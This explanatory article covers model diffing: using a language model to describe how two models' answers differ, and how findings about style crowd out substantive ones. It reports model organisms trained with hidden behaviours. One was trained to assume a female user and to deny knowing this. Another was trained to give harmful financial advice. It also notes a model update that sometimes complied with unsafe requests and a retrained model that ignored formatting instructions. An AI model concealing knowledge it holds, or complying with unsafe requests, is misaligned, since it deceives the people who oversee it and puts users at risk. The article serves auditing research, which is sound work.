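# Style Crowding Out Substance When Language Models Describe How Two Models Differ

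## How a language model is used to describe the differences between two others

Model diffing means comparing two language models to find out how their behaviour differs. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to respond to the text a user gives it, called the prompt. Companies often replace their models with newer, cheaper or retrained versions. The name comes from software engineering, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. According to GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing*, the phrase first appeared in a forum post on the views of Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic popularised it.

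In one form of model diffing, an auditor (anyone who has to judge what a model does) collects answers from two models and has a third language model describe in ordinary sentences how the two sets differ. Some other forms compare the models' internals, but this one needs only their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, concentrate on this form because it also works on models that a company sells access to without publishing, and on models from rival companies.

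### Why auditors want it

Researchers usually examine a model with a fixed list of questions and a rule for scoring the answers, both written in advance. Such a test measures only what its designers thought to include, so a test of arithmetic will not show that a new version has begun to flatter people. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) calls the behaviours that these tests miss "unknown unknowns". Many tests of behaviour also reduce each answer to a single word such as "yes" or "no". *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) notes that two models can agree on that word but then justify or qualify it quite differently.

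A well-documented failure of this sort happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its tests of behaviour had generally looked good, that a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and that nothing in its release process tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off but did not flag sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some of them were more concerned with the change in tone and style. Anthropic has since suggested that comparing the update with its predecessor might have caught the problem. That is plausible, but a language model that reads the same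 answers can also focus on tone and style, as the testers did.

### Where the method came from

The procedure predates its use on models. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) set out to describe how any two bodies of text differ, such as last year's opinions on Twitter and this year's. They looked for a short description that is true more often of one body of text than of the other. It could be as shallow as "is longer in sentence length" or as meaningful as "is optimistic about the pandemic".

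The system used two models. The first, the proposer, was GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It was given five texts from each group and completed a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with different texts gave sixty candidate descriptions. Because five texts give little information about a whole group, a second model checked every candidate on 400 random pairs, each with one text from either group. The system kept the five candidates that most often led the second model to pick the text from the correct group.

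Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 sets of texts that people had already described. A mid-sized GPT-3 on its own came close to the human description in 4 of the 54 cases (7%). Adding the checking model raised that number to 17. Training the proposer further as well raised the share to 61%, and the largest version of GPT-3 reached 76%. A good part of the early gain came from throwing out bad guesses, and later systems still use one model to propose descriptions and another to judge them.

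Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, applied the idea to the answers of two language models. Both models answer the same prompts, so the judge can now compare the texts in pairs. Dunlap and colleagues wanted to find "vibes", qualities such as tone, formatting and writing style that users notice but tests of correctness don't measure. A report full of style was therefore a success for them, but auditors who adopted the method had a different purpose.

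### One comparison, step by step

Kempf and colleagues followed the usual sequence in their comparisons. They began with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. WildChat covers many subjects and is not designed to reveal any particular difference between models. Model A and Model B each answered every prompt once.

The proposer, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each prompt with its two answers and listed the differences it found, attributing each to A or B. This produced many remarks, a lot of them near-duplicates. Software converted each remark into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for remarks of similar meaning, and used these to group the remarks into clusters. Gemini summarised each cluster in a sentence such as "Provides short and concise answers". The method attributed each sentence to the model that most remarks in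 its cluster had named, and discarded clusters in which fewer than 65% of the remarks agreed on the model. The result is a list of hypotheses, or candidate descriptions of how the models differ, such as "Model A gives shorter answers than Model B".

The judge then receives a hypothesis, a prompt and the two answers, and returns Model A, Model B or neither. Kempf and colleagues did not tell the judge which model the hypothesis favours, and they swapped the order of the two answers at random because language models can favour whichever answer comes first. They first ran the judge on the answers from which the hypotheses came, to remove any hypotheses that did not fit them. They then ran it on answers to 500 prompts that the proposer had not received, because some patterns found in a set of text are accidents of that particular text.

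The auditor finally gets a report: the surviving hypotheses, with figures for how often and how reliably each one holds.

Other versions follow the same sequence of steps but change the details. Pope and colleagues show their proposer about twenty pairs of answers on related prompts and ask for one hypothesis. Their judge scores a single answer from 0 to 100 without knowing which model wrote it. They keep the hypotheses that pass a statistical test, corrected for the number of hypotheses, and another model condenses those into themes. In a newer variant, from Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a language model writes its own prompts and uses the replies to choose the next ones, because a fixed set of prompts may miss a rare difference.

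Some proposers work from a model's internal activity instead of reading the text. Kempf and colleagues also tested one that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks this activity into many features, few of them active at any moment and many of them interpretable one by one. The proposer runs both sets of answers through one "reader" model, counts how often each feature is active for each set, and turns the largest gaps into hypotheses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that retraining an SAE from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features.

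### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues score a hypothesis with two numbers. Write $h$ for the hypothesis and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the $n$ held-out prompts, each with its pair of answers. The verdict $J(h, t_i)$ is 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. Then

$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}.$$

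Frequency is the share of answer pairs to which the hypothesis applies. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it points to the right model.

An invented hypothesis, "Model A advises users to see a doctor more often than Model B does", can be tested on ten pairs of answers to health questions. Suppose the judge picks Model A in five pairs, Model B in one, and neither in four. The hypothesis applies to six of the ten pairs, so its frequency is 0.6. It is correct in five of those six, so its accuracy is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

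The frequency also depends on the prompts. If only 30 of 1,000 general prompts gave either model a reason to mention a doctor, the same hypothesis could score at most 0.03, however strong the habit.

Earlier work often used a single score, the frequency difference: the share of pairs in which the hypothesis points to the right model minus the share in which it points to the wrong one. In the example that is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. It follows from the other two numbers as

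$$f(h) \cdot (2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1),$$

and Kempf and colleagues object that it blends two things an auditor would want to keep apart. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is right every time has a frequency difference of 0.1. So does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. The first could be a rare and dangerous habit, while the second is hardly better than a coin toss.

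### Style and substance

A stylistic difference is a difference in how an answer is written, meaning its length, formatting, tone, hedging or wording. For example, one model might compare two phones in a table while the other uses a paragraph, or one might use a friendly, casual tone while the other is formal.

A substantive difference is a difference in what a model recommends, values, pursues, refuses or conceals. For example, one model might tell a user to put all their savings into a single speculative share, while the other advises against it. Anthropic compared an OpenAI model with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that one refused to reproduce song lyrics while the other tried to.

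An auditor may well find both harmless traits of style and harmful behaviours in the same model. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the typical case as a retrained model with several unknown behaviours of both kinds. One example of a harmful behaviour is a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a secret cue triggers.

Hedging is hard to classify as style or substance. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines it as language that softens a statement, such as "somewhat" and "possibly", which makes it sound like a matter of wording. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Model A answers that they are, while Model B answers that they probably are, but that it may depend on the dose. The difference is substantive if the evidence is thin, because Model A has left out something the user needed to know. But if Model B attaches "probably" to everything, even to its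 answer about the capital of France, the word carries no information and the difference is one of style.

A model may hedge to mark real uncertainty or only to sound hesitant, and the words look the same either way. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that research on detecting hedges does not separate the two. A workable rule is to count hedging as stylistic unless it changes what a sensible reader would do, or one model hedges where the facts are uncertain and the other does not. Applying this rule requires reading the answers, because a hypothesis like "Model B hedges more" could describe either kind of hedging.

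The stylistic differences in these reports are usually real, and they matter to people who use a model every day. For example, Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of a Gemini model and found that the newer one used more tables, which a count confirmed. The problem is that stylistic findings take space and attention away from findings about substance. Zhong and colleagues' system returned only five descriptions, and even when a report has no fixed limit, its reader will stop at some point.

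Crowding out happens when stylistic differences take up space in a report that should have gone to substantive differences present in the data. A difference that is absent from the data can't be crowded out. For example, Kempf and colleagues examined a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and it hardly ever showed this assumption on ordinary prompts. No proposer could have found it in those answers, so the remedy in such a case is better prompts.

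### Models with a known difference

Nobody has a full list of the differences between two ordinary models, so nobody can tell what a report has left out. Researchers avoid this problem by using model organisms, which are models they have given a known unusual behaviour. A comparison of the model organism with the original model should find this behaviour, called the target behaviour.

Researchers can make a model organism by further training or with a hidden instruction. The model with the assumption about women was made by further training, and Kempf and colleagues also used one trained on risky financial advice. Pope and colleagues gave one of two otherwise identical models a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, and did this for each of 36 personas. Google DeepMind used conditional instructions, such as never writing the letter "e" when the question is about maths, and inserted them only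 when the prompt met the condition, so that the model would otherwise behave as before.

Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that trained model organisms generally differ from the original model in other ways besides the one the trainers wanted, and that some of these differences are more conspicuous. For example, the model trained to assume a female user also writes shorter and plainer answers than its original. A report that mentions only the shorter answers is therefore correct but misses the target behaviour.

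## Recognising the problem: what uncorrected comparisons report

In an uncorrected comparison, the auditor asks how two models differ without filtering out differences of style. Several research teams have published such comparisons. Some compared a model organism with its original, where the target behaviour is known. Others compared ordinary commercial models, where a report mostly about style may be correct.

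### A model trained on risky financial advice

Kempf and colleagues compared three pairs of models, using two proposers on each pair, the SAE method and a language model that read the answers. The first pair was Qwen 2.5, a small open model from Alibaba, and a copy further trained on risky financial advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad advice also behaves badly on other subjects.

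Both proposers reported the harmful advice. Kempf and colleagues give three example hypotheses from each proposer, and the table sorts them by frequency difference.

| Hypothesis about the retrained Qwen | Proposer | Frequency | Accuracy | Frequency difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Often invents facts | Language model | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
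| Gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often simplified or overconfident | SAE | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.16 |
| Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | SAE | 9.0% | 91.1% | 0.07 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Uses more pronouns that refer back, and promotes aggressive growth strategies | SAE | 3.4% | 82.4% | 0.02 |

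The retrained model's answers are indeed shorter, averaging 68.1 tokens (words or pieces of words) against the original's 495.8. But the plainest statement of the harmful behaviour is fifth in the list of six, so an auditor who reads from the top reaches it late. It applied to only 17 of the 500 test pairs, but the judge picked the retrained model in all 17, which would happen by chance about once in 131,000 attempts.

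The low frequency probably reflects the prompts as much as the model, since a model asked for a story or code has few opportunities to recommend anything dangerous.

The two proposers described the harmful advice differently, and the judge found the SAE version in five times as many pairs. The SAE version is broader because it also covers advice that is "simplified or overly confident". An answer a seventh of the usual length has little room for caveats, so it will often look simplified and overconfident whatever it recommends. Some of the 17.2% may therefore reflect brevity rather than harmful advice. A hypothesis that mixes substance with style can score well, but the auditor can't tell from the score which of the two the judge found.

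The mixture can also hide harms. Two of the SAE hypotheses start with a point of grammar and mention the harm only afterwards. An auditor skimming the report for danger could easily take "uses more connecting words" for a note on writing style and skip the rest.

The report included the target behaviour, so strictly speaking, style did not crowd out substance here. Whether an auditor would see the behaviour depends on how the report is sorted and how far the auditor reads.

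### A model trained to assume a female user

The second pair was Google's Gemma 2 and the copy trained to assume that its user is a woman. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made this copy for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, to study how auditors might extract knowledge that a model has but denies having. The assumption is a substantive difference because it changes what the model recommends. In one training example, the user asks how much iron a person "with my characteristics" needs each day. The training answer is 18 mg, the figure for most women aged 19 to 50. For a companion model trained to assume that its user is a man, the answer is 8 mg. Both models were also trained to deny knowing the user's gender.

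Neither of Kempf and colleagues' proposers reported the assumption. The language model's main finding was that the retrained Gemma gives shorter and less detailed answers (frequency 83.0%, accuracy 97.3%). It also reported that the retrained model repeats itself (13.6% and 94.1%) and invents facts (26.5% and 72.0%). The SAE method also reported shorter, more direct answers, along with occasional breakdowns into repetitive or nonsensical text. Its most frequent published finding was that the original model gives more structured explanations with section headers (86.8% and 97.9%).

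These findings closely resemble those for Qwen. The two retrained models had unrelated target behaviours, yet the language model said nearly as often of one as of the other that its responses were shorter, and it described both as prone to invent facts. Without the one line about harmful advice, an auditor with both lists would struggle to tell which model had learned to give bad financial advice and which had learned to assume a woman.

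Some of these differences are substantive, since invented facts and text that breaks down matter a great deal to users. Kempf and colleagues describe the Gemma findings as true side effects of the training, which is fair.

### Two releases of the same commercial model

The third pair had no planted difference. It compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google, with a preview from September 2025. Both proposers found that the preview formats its answers more heavily. The language model reported more tables (11.4% frequency, 96.5% accuracy) and more headings and distinct sections (87.4% frequency, 70.0% accuracy), and described the stable version as more "narrative-driven". The SAE method reported more headers and lists, more mathematical notation, and more of the pipe and hyphen characters that form tables.

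Kempf and colleagues checked some of this by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented these changes, so the comparison did reveal something new.

All six published examples for this pair concern presentation. The report would look the same whether the two releases differ only in presentation, which is plausible for two versions of one product, or also differ in what they refuse or recommend and neither proposer noticed.

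Many of the hypotheses were also weak. On this pair of models, those from the language model had an average accuracy of 63.4% and those from the SAE method 72.3%, while both averaged above 87% on the two model organisms. At 63.4%, a hypothesis names the wrong model in more than a third of the cases where it applies. An auditor can't tell this from the wording of the report, which is equally confident for every hypothesis.

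### Descriptions of rival chatbots

Models from different companies should differ in more than formatting, because different people trained them to different standards. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT two answers to the same prompt, one written by ChatGPT and one by Anthropic's Claude, with the names removed, and asked for the distinguishing features of each. After 35 pairs, ChatGPT condensed its notes into five points per model.

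The first proposer model described ChatGPT's answers as detailed, technical in vocabulary, slow to reach the point, heavily formatted and comprehensive. It described Claude's as concise, plainly worded, direct from the first line, lightly formatted and focused on essentials. The researchers got much the same results with Claude, Grok and Gemini as proposers. They also compared Grok with Gemini, Llama with Gemma, and Qwen with Mistral. In each pair, one model was described as fuller and more structured and the other as simpler or more conversational.

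This is weaker evidence of crowding out than it first appears, because the instructions told the proposer to consider tone, word choice, opening lines, formatting and content, which left one point in five for substance. The proposers' use of that point is stronger evidence. Under "content", ChatGPT wrote that one model offers rich detail and the other avoids it, and the remaining proposers also wrote about depth and concision, which are largely matters of length. None of the final points mentions what either model refuses to do, or whose side it takes in a dispute.

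The closest thing to an exception came from Claude as proposer, which described Claude's own answers as cautious and inclined to acknowledge limitations. That could be a substantive difference if the caution appears where the facts are uncertain. The other three proposers left it out of their final points. The proposers also disagreed about tone. Claude described ChatGPT's answers as "authoritative and formal", while Grok described them as "warm and informative". When several proposers agree that a model writes at length and uses headings, the auditor can accept this and confirm it with a count. Proposers agree less often about tone, and one proposer's description of it deserves less trust.

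There is also some evidence that the descriptions left things out. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots had written an answer. They then had another model summarise every answer in one paragraph, which removes most of the formatting and much of the wording. A classifier trained on the summaries still named the right chatbot 58.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The remaining differences may partly be in level of detail again, but some may well be in content, which an auditor could not learn about from five points on presentation.

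### Methods that select differences by calculation

The proposer may be one cause of the focus on style, since language models have read many comparisons of writing style and may just be good at producing more. If this were the only cause, methods that pick out differences by calculation, before any language model describes them, should find differences other than style.

The SAE method selects features by how often they are active and only then has a language model put them into words. It did well on the Qwen pair, where its version of the harmful-advice finding had a higher frequency than the language model's. On the other two pairs it reported mostly length, structure and symbols, and its descriptions were often narrower than the language model's. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate each hypothesis for abstraction, from 1 for a single word or symbol to 5 for a broad pattern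 of behaviour. Average ratings on the three pairs ranged from 3.8 to 4.3 for the language-model proposer and from 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method. The hypothesis about pipes and hyphens scored 1.33.

They also tried a method based on token divergence. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers ran the same answer through both models and looked for positions where the two sets of probabilities were far apart. They scored position $i$ as

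$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_i}{H_{1,i} + H_{2,i}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other, and $H_{1,i}$ and $H_{2,i}$ are the entropies, which measure how spread out each model's probabilities are. The score is high where each model puts nearly all its probability on a single token and the two tokens differ. At the highest-scoring positions, the researchers generated twenty short continuations of the answer from each model and had a language model describe them.

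The published examples come from the two Gemini releases. In an answer about a system of equations, the preview wrote two dollar signs before a formula all twenty times, and the stable version wrote one. When asked for an anniversary message, the preview always introduced each option with a heading, and the stable version always used bold type. Kempf and colleagues found no differences more interesting than these with this method, and suggested that token-level methods may be inherently bad at finding abstract differences.

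The ranking formula probably contributes to this result because it divides by the entropies, which moves positions where a model is undecided about the next word down the list. A model usually has one fixed way to begin a mathematical formula or a heading, so it is nearly certain there. Reckless advice can begin in dozens of ways, so a model about to give some may be quite undecided. The result also comes from a pair of models with no known substantive difference, so it can't show that the method would miss one.

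*Diff Mining* gives a reason to doubt the more general suggestion. Its method also compares two models token by token, but on ordinary web text instead of on their own answers. For each token $v$ and each stretch of text $x$ it calculates

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{retrained}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x),$$

where $\ell^v(x)$ is the raw score that a model gives to $v$ as the next token, before the scores become probabilities. It then counts which tokens most often appear among the largest increases. A token can rise in this count without ever becoming likely enough for the model to write it.

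In one test, the retrained model had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in code. A version of the method that groups tokens which rise together produced one group about baking, in English and Chinese, and another about code. It also produced a third group, almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings in the training documents. On models with a set of planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases, without anyone searching for a particular one.

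This method shows that comparing tokens can turn up more than punctuation, but it doesn't replace reading the models' answers. It needs both models' raw scores, which companies seldom give to outsiders, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. It also returns words such as "culinary", which a person or another model has to interpret.

Style therefore turns up under several quite different procedures. The proposer may well make the problem worse, but using a different kind of proposer doesn't reliably solve it.

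### An agent that chose its own prompts

Google DeepMind also tried to find the hidden assumption in the retrained Gemma, using its agent that writes its own prompts. The agent could send prompts to both models for up to ten rounds and get up to five answers from each model per prompt. The team instructed it to look for novel or surprising differences and to assume at first that the models were identical, and allowed it to report that it had found nothing. They ran the agent fifty times, each time from a different opening prompt.

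The agent found several differences between the retrained Gemma and the original, and Google DeepMind confirmed some of them by spot checks. None was the assumption about the user's gender. The team published three:

- The original gives long, structured answers with headers and bullet points, while the retrained model writes a single concise paragraph.
- In situations where safety is at stake, the original states that it is an AI and cannot give medical advice, for example, while the retrained model offers support without that disclaimer.
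- The original puts code in code blocks and explains it, while the retrained model gives raw text and only the final answer, even when the prompt explicitly asks for formatting.

The first is plainly about style, but the other two mix style and substance. A missing disclaimer could lead a reader to rely on medical advice that they would otherwise have checked, so it counts as substantive under the rule for hedging. Ignoring an explicit request for formatting is a failure to follow instructions. An auditor who crossed out everything that mentions formatting or tone would miss both problems.

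The same agent could find substantive differences between other models. It compared three pairs of ordinary Gemini models, and another language model chose the three most interesting findings for each pair. The nine findings included emojis in enthusiastic writing, an extra line break at the end of every answer and a stock heading after code, but two concerned refusals. One model added suicide helplines when it refused requests for weapons instructions, while its successor did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. In another pair, the newer model sometimes complied with unsafe requests that the older one refused. The agent had also often identified instructions that the team planted, so its failure on Gemma needs an explanation specific to that model.

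### Where the short answers came from

A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post noted that the training examples that taught Gemma about the user's gender are single paragraphs with no headers or lists, unlike a chatbot's usual style. A model trained on them would also learn to write that way. The reader suggested instead telling the original model that the user is female, asking it questions about more than gender, and training on the answers it writes in its own style. A model organism made this way would probably have fewer conspicuous side effects.

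The explanation is convincing but may be incomplete, because the gender examples were a small part of the training. Cywiński and colleagues used 500 of them and added ten times as many unrelated conversations from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They added these because training on a small, narrow set can leave traces inside a model that make its secret unrealistically easy to find. The retrained Gemma could just as well have picked up its plain style from the Alpaca answers.

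In either case the style came from the training data, not from the assumption itself. This can happen whenever a company trains a model on text that somebody else wrote. An auditor with access to the training data can compare its average length and formatting with those of the original model's answers. If the retrained model's style has moved towards that of the data, the auditor can attribute the stylistic findings to the data and focus on the other findings.

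### Whether the answers contained the difference at all

Kempf and colleagues tested the obvious reading of the Gemma result, that the proposers detected the short answers but missed the assumption about gender, and found it mostly wrong.

They first checked that the training had worked. When asked what to wear to a wedding, the retrained model assumed the user was a woman. Cywiński and colleagues had already tested this more thoroughly with 400 two-choice questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender. The original model scored about at chance, while the retrained model scored about as well as the original did when told the user's gender.

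Kempf and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to bring out an assumption about gender. Only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. For each of these, they collected 200 new answers from both models and had a judge look for signs that the answer assumed a female user. The rate was below 7% for both models, with no statistically significant difference between them. If anything, the original model showed the assumption more often. At a rate of 7%, the 57 prompts would produce about four such answers from each model in the original set of 1,000.

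The researchers ran a larger test on the 513 highest-rated of 19,855 further WildChat prompts and again found no significant difference. Where the assumption did appear, it was inconsistent. When asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco, the retrained model addressed the reader "as a woman" in some answers and gave neutral advice in others, making the assumption 30% of the time.

The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one of them as assuming a female user. This inconsistency makes the measured rates less exact and could obscure a small difference, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large one on both sets of prompts.

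Kempf and colleagues' failure to find the assumption is therefore weak evidence of crowding out. Cywiński and colleagues had already warned that the model's behaviour often looks harmless and that its answers alone might not reveal the secret.

The agent's failure is harder to classify, because it could have asked about weddings and iron. One of its fifty opening prompts even invited the model to make fun of the user's outfit. If none of its conversations turned to a subject where gender matters, it asked about the wrong subjects. If some did, and the retrained model answered as though the user were a woman, then the agent had the evidence but wrote about headers instead. The conversation records would show which happened. For comparison, Pope and colleagues recovered their planted personas in every run, but those personas showed up across most subjects.

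### Finding out where a difference was lost

A substantive difference can be missing from a report, or from the part that people read, for one of three reasons. It may be absent from the outputs, the proposer may have missed it, or a later step may have ranked it low or dropped it after the proposer mentioned it. The remedies have little in common, so it helps to identify the cause before changing anything.

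The check starts from a particular behaviour, which for a model organism is the target behaviour. In a real audit, the auditor has to write down a few differences that would matter if they existed, such as "Model B recommends riskier investments" or "Model B complies with more dangerous requests". The judge can test these on the answers already collected, without using the proposer.

**The behaviour may be absent from the outputs.** In that case, the judge finds no difference, and neither does a person who reads the answers to the most relevant prompts. The human reading matters because the judge can be erratic, as it was over Morocco. Asking both models a few pointed questions, like the one about the wedding, will then show whether the behaviour exists. If it does, the comparison needs other prompts, and correcting for style will not help.

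**Present but never proposed.** The judge confirms the difference in some pairs, but the proposer never mentioned it. To check for this, the auditor reads the proposer's original remarks, from before any grouping or summarising, on only the pairs where the judge found the behaviour. Suppose that in one pair Model B tells a user to put all their savings into a single share, and the only remarks are that B is shorter and uses no bullet points. This is the purest form of crowding out, because the pair contained the difference and the proposer described only style.

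The auditor should also check that the proposer received those pairs. If 3.4% of the pairs in a set show harmful advice, a random sample of twenty has about an even chance of containing none of them. A proposer that received none needs more pairs, or better chosen ones, before anyone attributes its output to a bias toward style.

**Proposed but ranked low or dropped.** The difference appears in the original remarks but is missing from the final report or near the bottom of it. Several steps in a procedure like Kempf and colleagues' could cause this. Remarks about an unusual behaviour may be too few to form a cluster. A cluster of remarks about brief, reckless advice may be summarised as "gives concise advice".

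The rule that at least 65% of a cluster's remarks must name the same model can also remove a real difference. Suppose 60 of 100 remarks about refusals name Model A as the one that refuses more, and 40 name Model B. The models may really differ, perhaps because A refuses more on medical questions and B on legal ones, but the rule discards the whole cluster.

Finally, the order of the list can bury an important finding. The finding about Qwen's harmful advice passed every earlier step but ranked far below brevity when the list was sorted by frequency. This loss is the easiest to repair, because the finding is already in the list and only needs to be ranked higher.

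The final report alone can't show whether the proposer overlooked a difference or a later step removed it. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs the proposer's original remarks, the cluster to which each one went, and a list of the discarded hypotheses with the reason for each. Many auditors would not think to keep these records. Testing a list of suspected behaviours covers only what the auditor has thought of, and the purpose of the comparison was to find the rest. A partial remedy is for the auditor to read a few dozen random pairs without looking at the proposer's remarks, write down what seems important, and then compare these notes with the remarks.

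## Why differences of style are reported first

When Kempf and colleagues tested the retrained Qwen, the judge found harmful advice in 3.4% of the pairs and a difference in length in 82.6%. Their procedure reported the harmful advice, but far down the list. Other procedures sample, group and score differently, and several would probably have missed it altogether. Following this behaviour through each step shows where it could be lost, assuming it stays as frequent as it was on Kempf and colleagues' prompts.

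### What a small sample contains

Many proposers read a small batch of answers at a time. Write $p$ for the frequency of a behaviour and $n$ for the number of pairs in a batch. If the auditor draws the pairs at random, a batch contains $np$ cases on average, and

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n,$$

$$P(\text{at least two}) = 1-(1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

Pope and colleagues use batches of about 20 pairs. If harmful advice appears in 3.4% of pairs, a batch of 20 contains 0.68 cases on average. The chance of at least one case is about 50%, and of at least two, about 15%. The length difference appears in 16 or 17 of the 20 pairs.

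The 15% chance is probably the more important of the two, because a proposer has to find a pattern and a single reckless answer looks like an accident. Pope and colleagues also ask for only one hypothesis per batch, so the proposer would have to choose harmful advice over brevity. The chance that harmful advice appears in even half of the 20 pairs is below one in a billion.

Some procedures use smaller batches. Dunlap and colleagues usually show their proposer five pairs at a time. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots that search the web with chatbots that do not, and showed their proposer eight answers from each side at a time. The table applies the two formulas to all three batch sizes.

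| Procedure | Pairs in a batch | Harmful advice at least once | Harmful advice at least twice | Pairs that differ in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlap and colleagues | 5 | 16% | 1% | 4.1 |
| Miroyan and colleagues | 8 | 24% | 3% | 6.6 |
| Pope and colleagues | 20 | 50% | 15% | 16.5 |

Repetition partly makes up for this. Miroyan and colleagues ran 32 rounds, so about eight would contain harmful advice at least once, and about one would contain it twice. The proposer would very likely see harmful advice, but it would nearly always see more examples of brevity.

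Grouping prompts by subject may help more. Pope and colleagues draw each batch from related prompts, and a batch containing only questions about money could include far more than 0.68 cases of harmful advice. This only works for behaviours tied to a subject. Kempf and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by having the proposer read every pair separately. At a rate of 3.4%, about 34 of their 1,000 pairs would show harmful advice, and the proposer could mention it each time.

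These figures follow from arithmetic, and they cover only what reaches the proposer. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, tested what a proposer then reports. They built two groups of summaries of US Congress bills and planted six differences in subject between them, three in social policy and three in government and the economy. Within health, for example, one group's bills might deal with mental health and the other's with the drug industry. The proposer's task was to recover the three social-policy differences. Xu and colleagues then cut the share of social-policy bills in one group from 50% to 35%, and then to 20%.

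They scored each description from 0 to 1 by how well it picked out the same bills as the true one. The proposer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 0.33 with an even split, 0.16 at 35% and 0.09 at 20%. When they gave it 20 examples taken from exactly the right bills, it scored about 0.7 every time, so it could recognise and describe the difference when the examples isolated it. At the 20% setting, the proposer did worse than even descriptions written from arbitrarily divided bills, which scored 0.23, presumably because it described the larger differences instead.

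All the planted differences in this experiment were in content, so a rare difference can be displaced by another even without a preference for style. However, the experiment doesn't isolate rarity. As social-policy bills became rarer in one group, they became more common in the other, so the groups also differed more in general subject. This strengthened a competing difference while the target difference weakened. An auditor of the retrained Qwen faces the same combination, because the harm is rare and the difference in length is very large.

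### Which answers the proposer receives

Some procedures choose the proposer's examples instead of drawing them at random. Zhong and colleagues did this because two groups of text usually overlap, and a random handful may include texts that do not show the difference. They trained a classifier to tell the groups apart and found the texts it classified most confidently. A third of their candidate descriptions came from the top 5% of texts, a third from the top 20%, and a third from the whole set. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2023 successor to their system also chose its examples with a classifier.

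This selection probably favours style, although neither team tested that. Suppose an auditor applied it to 500 answers from the retrained Qwen. Length is an easy clue, so the classifier would be most confident about very short answers, which are typical of this model. The top 5% is 25 answers. If harmful advice is no more common among these than elsewhere, they contain 0.85 cases on average, the same as a random 25. But all 25 would be very short, so the selection would make the difference in length more noticeable without including any more harmful advice on average.

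A classifier could also select harmful advice more often than chance, because such advice pointed to the retrained model every time it appeared. But learning this clue would add little to its accuracy, since only 17 of the 500 answers contain harmful advice and length already separates the models so well. To check whether length is driving the selection, an auditor can compare the average length of the selected answers with that of the rest. Dunlap and colleagues' later rounds counteract selection by length, because they use pairs that the differences found so far do not explain.

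### What the instructions ask for

Miroyan and colleagues told their proposer that it had only a small portion of the data and that "I want the differences to be general". They asked for three differences, with the most common first. Another model then reduced the results of all the rounds to "the five most common distinct properties". These instructions are sensible when there are only eight answers from each side, since a difference that occurs once may well be an accident, but they also steer the proposer away from a behaviour that occurs in one pair out of thirty.

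The differences that Miroyan and colleagues published between the two kinds of chatbot fit these instructions. On some types of question, the chatbots with web search gave more exact figures, more names and statistics, more background before the answer, or more statements of their own limitations. The chatbots without it used more lists and headings when they processed text. Each of these five properties applied to at least 54% of the answers from the side it described. Four of them concern detail and layout, while the statements of limitations could be substantive under the rule for hedging. Miroyan and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with other instructions, so the instructions are a likely but unproven cause of this pattern.

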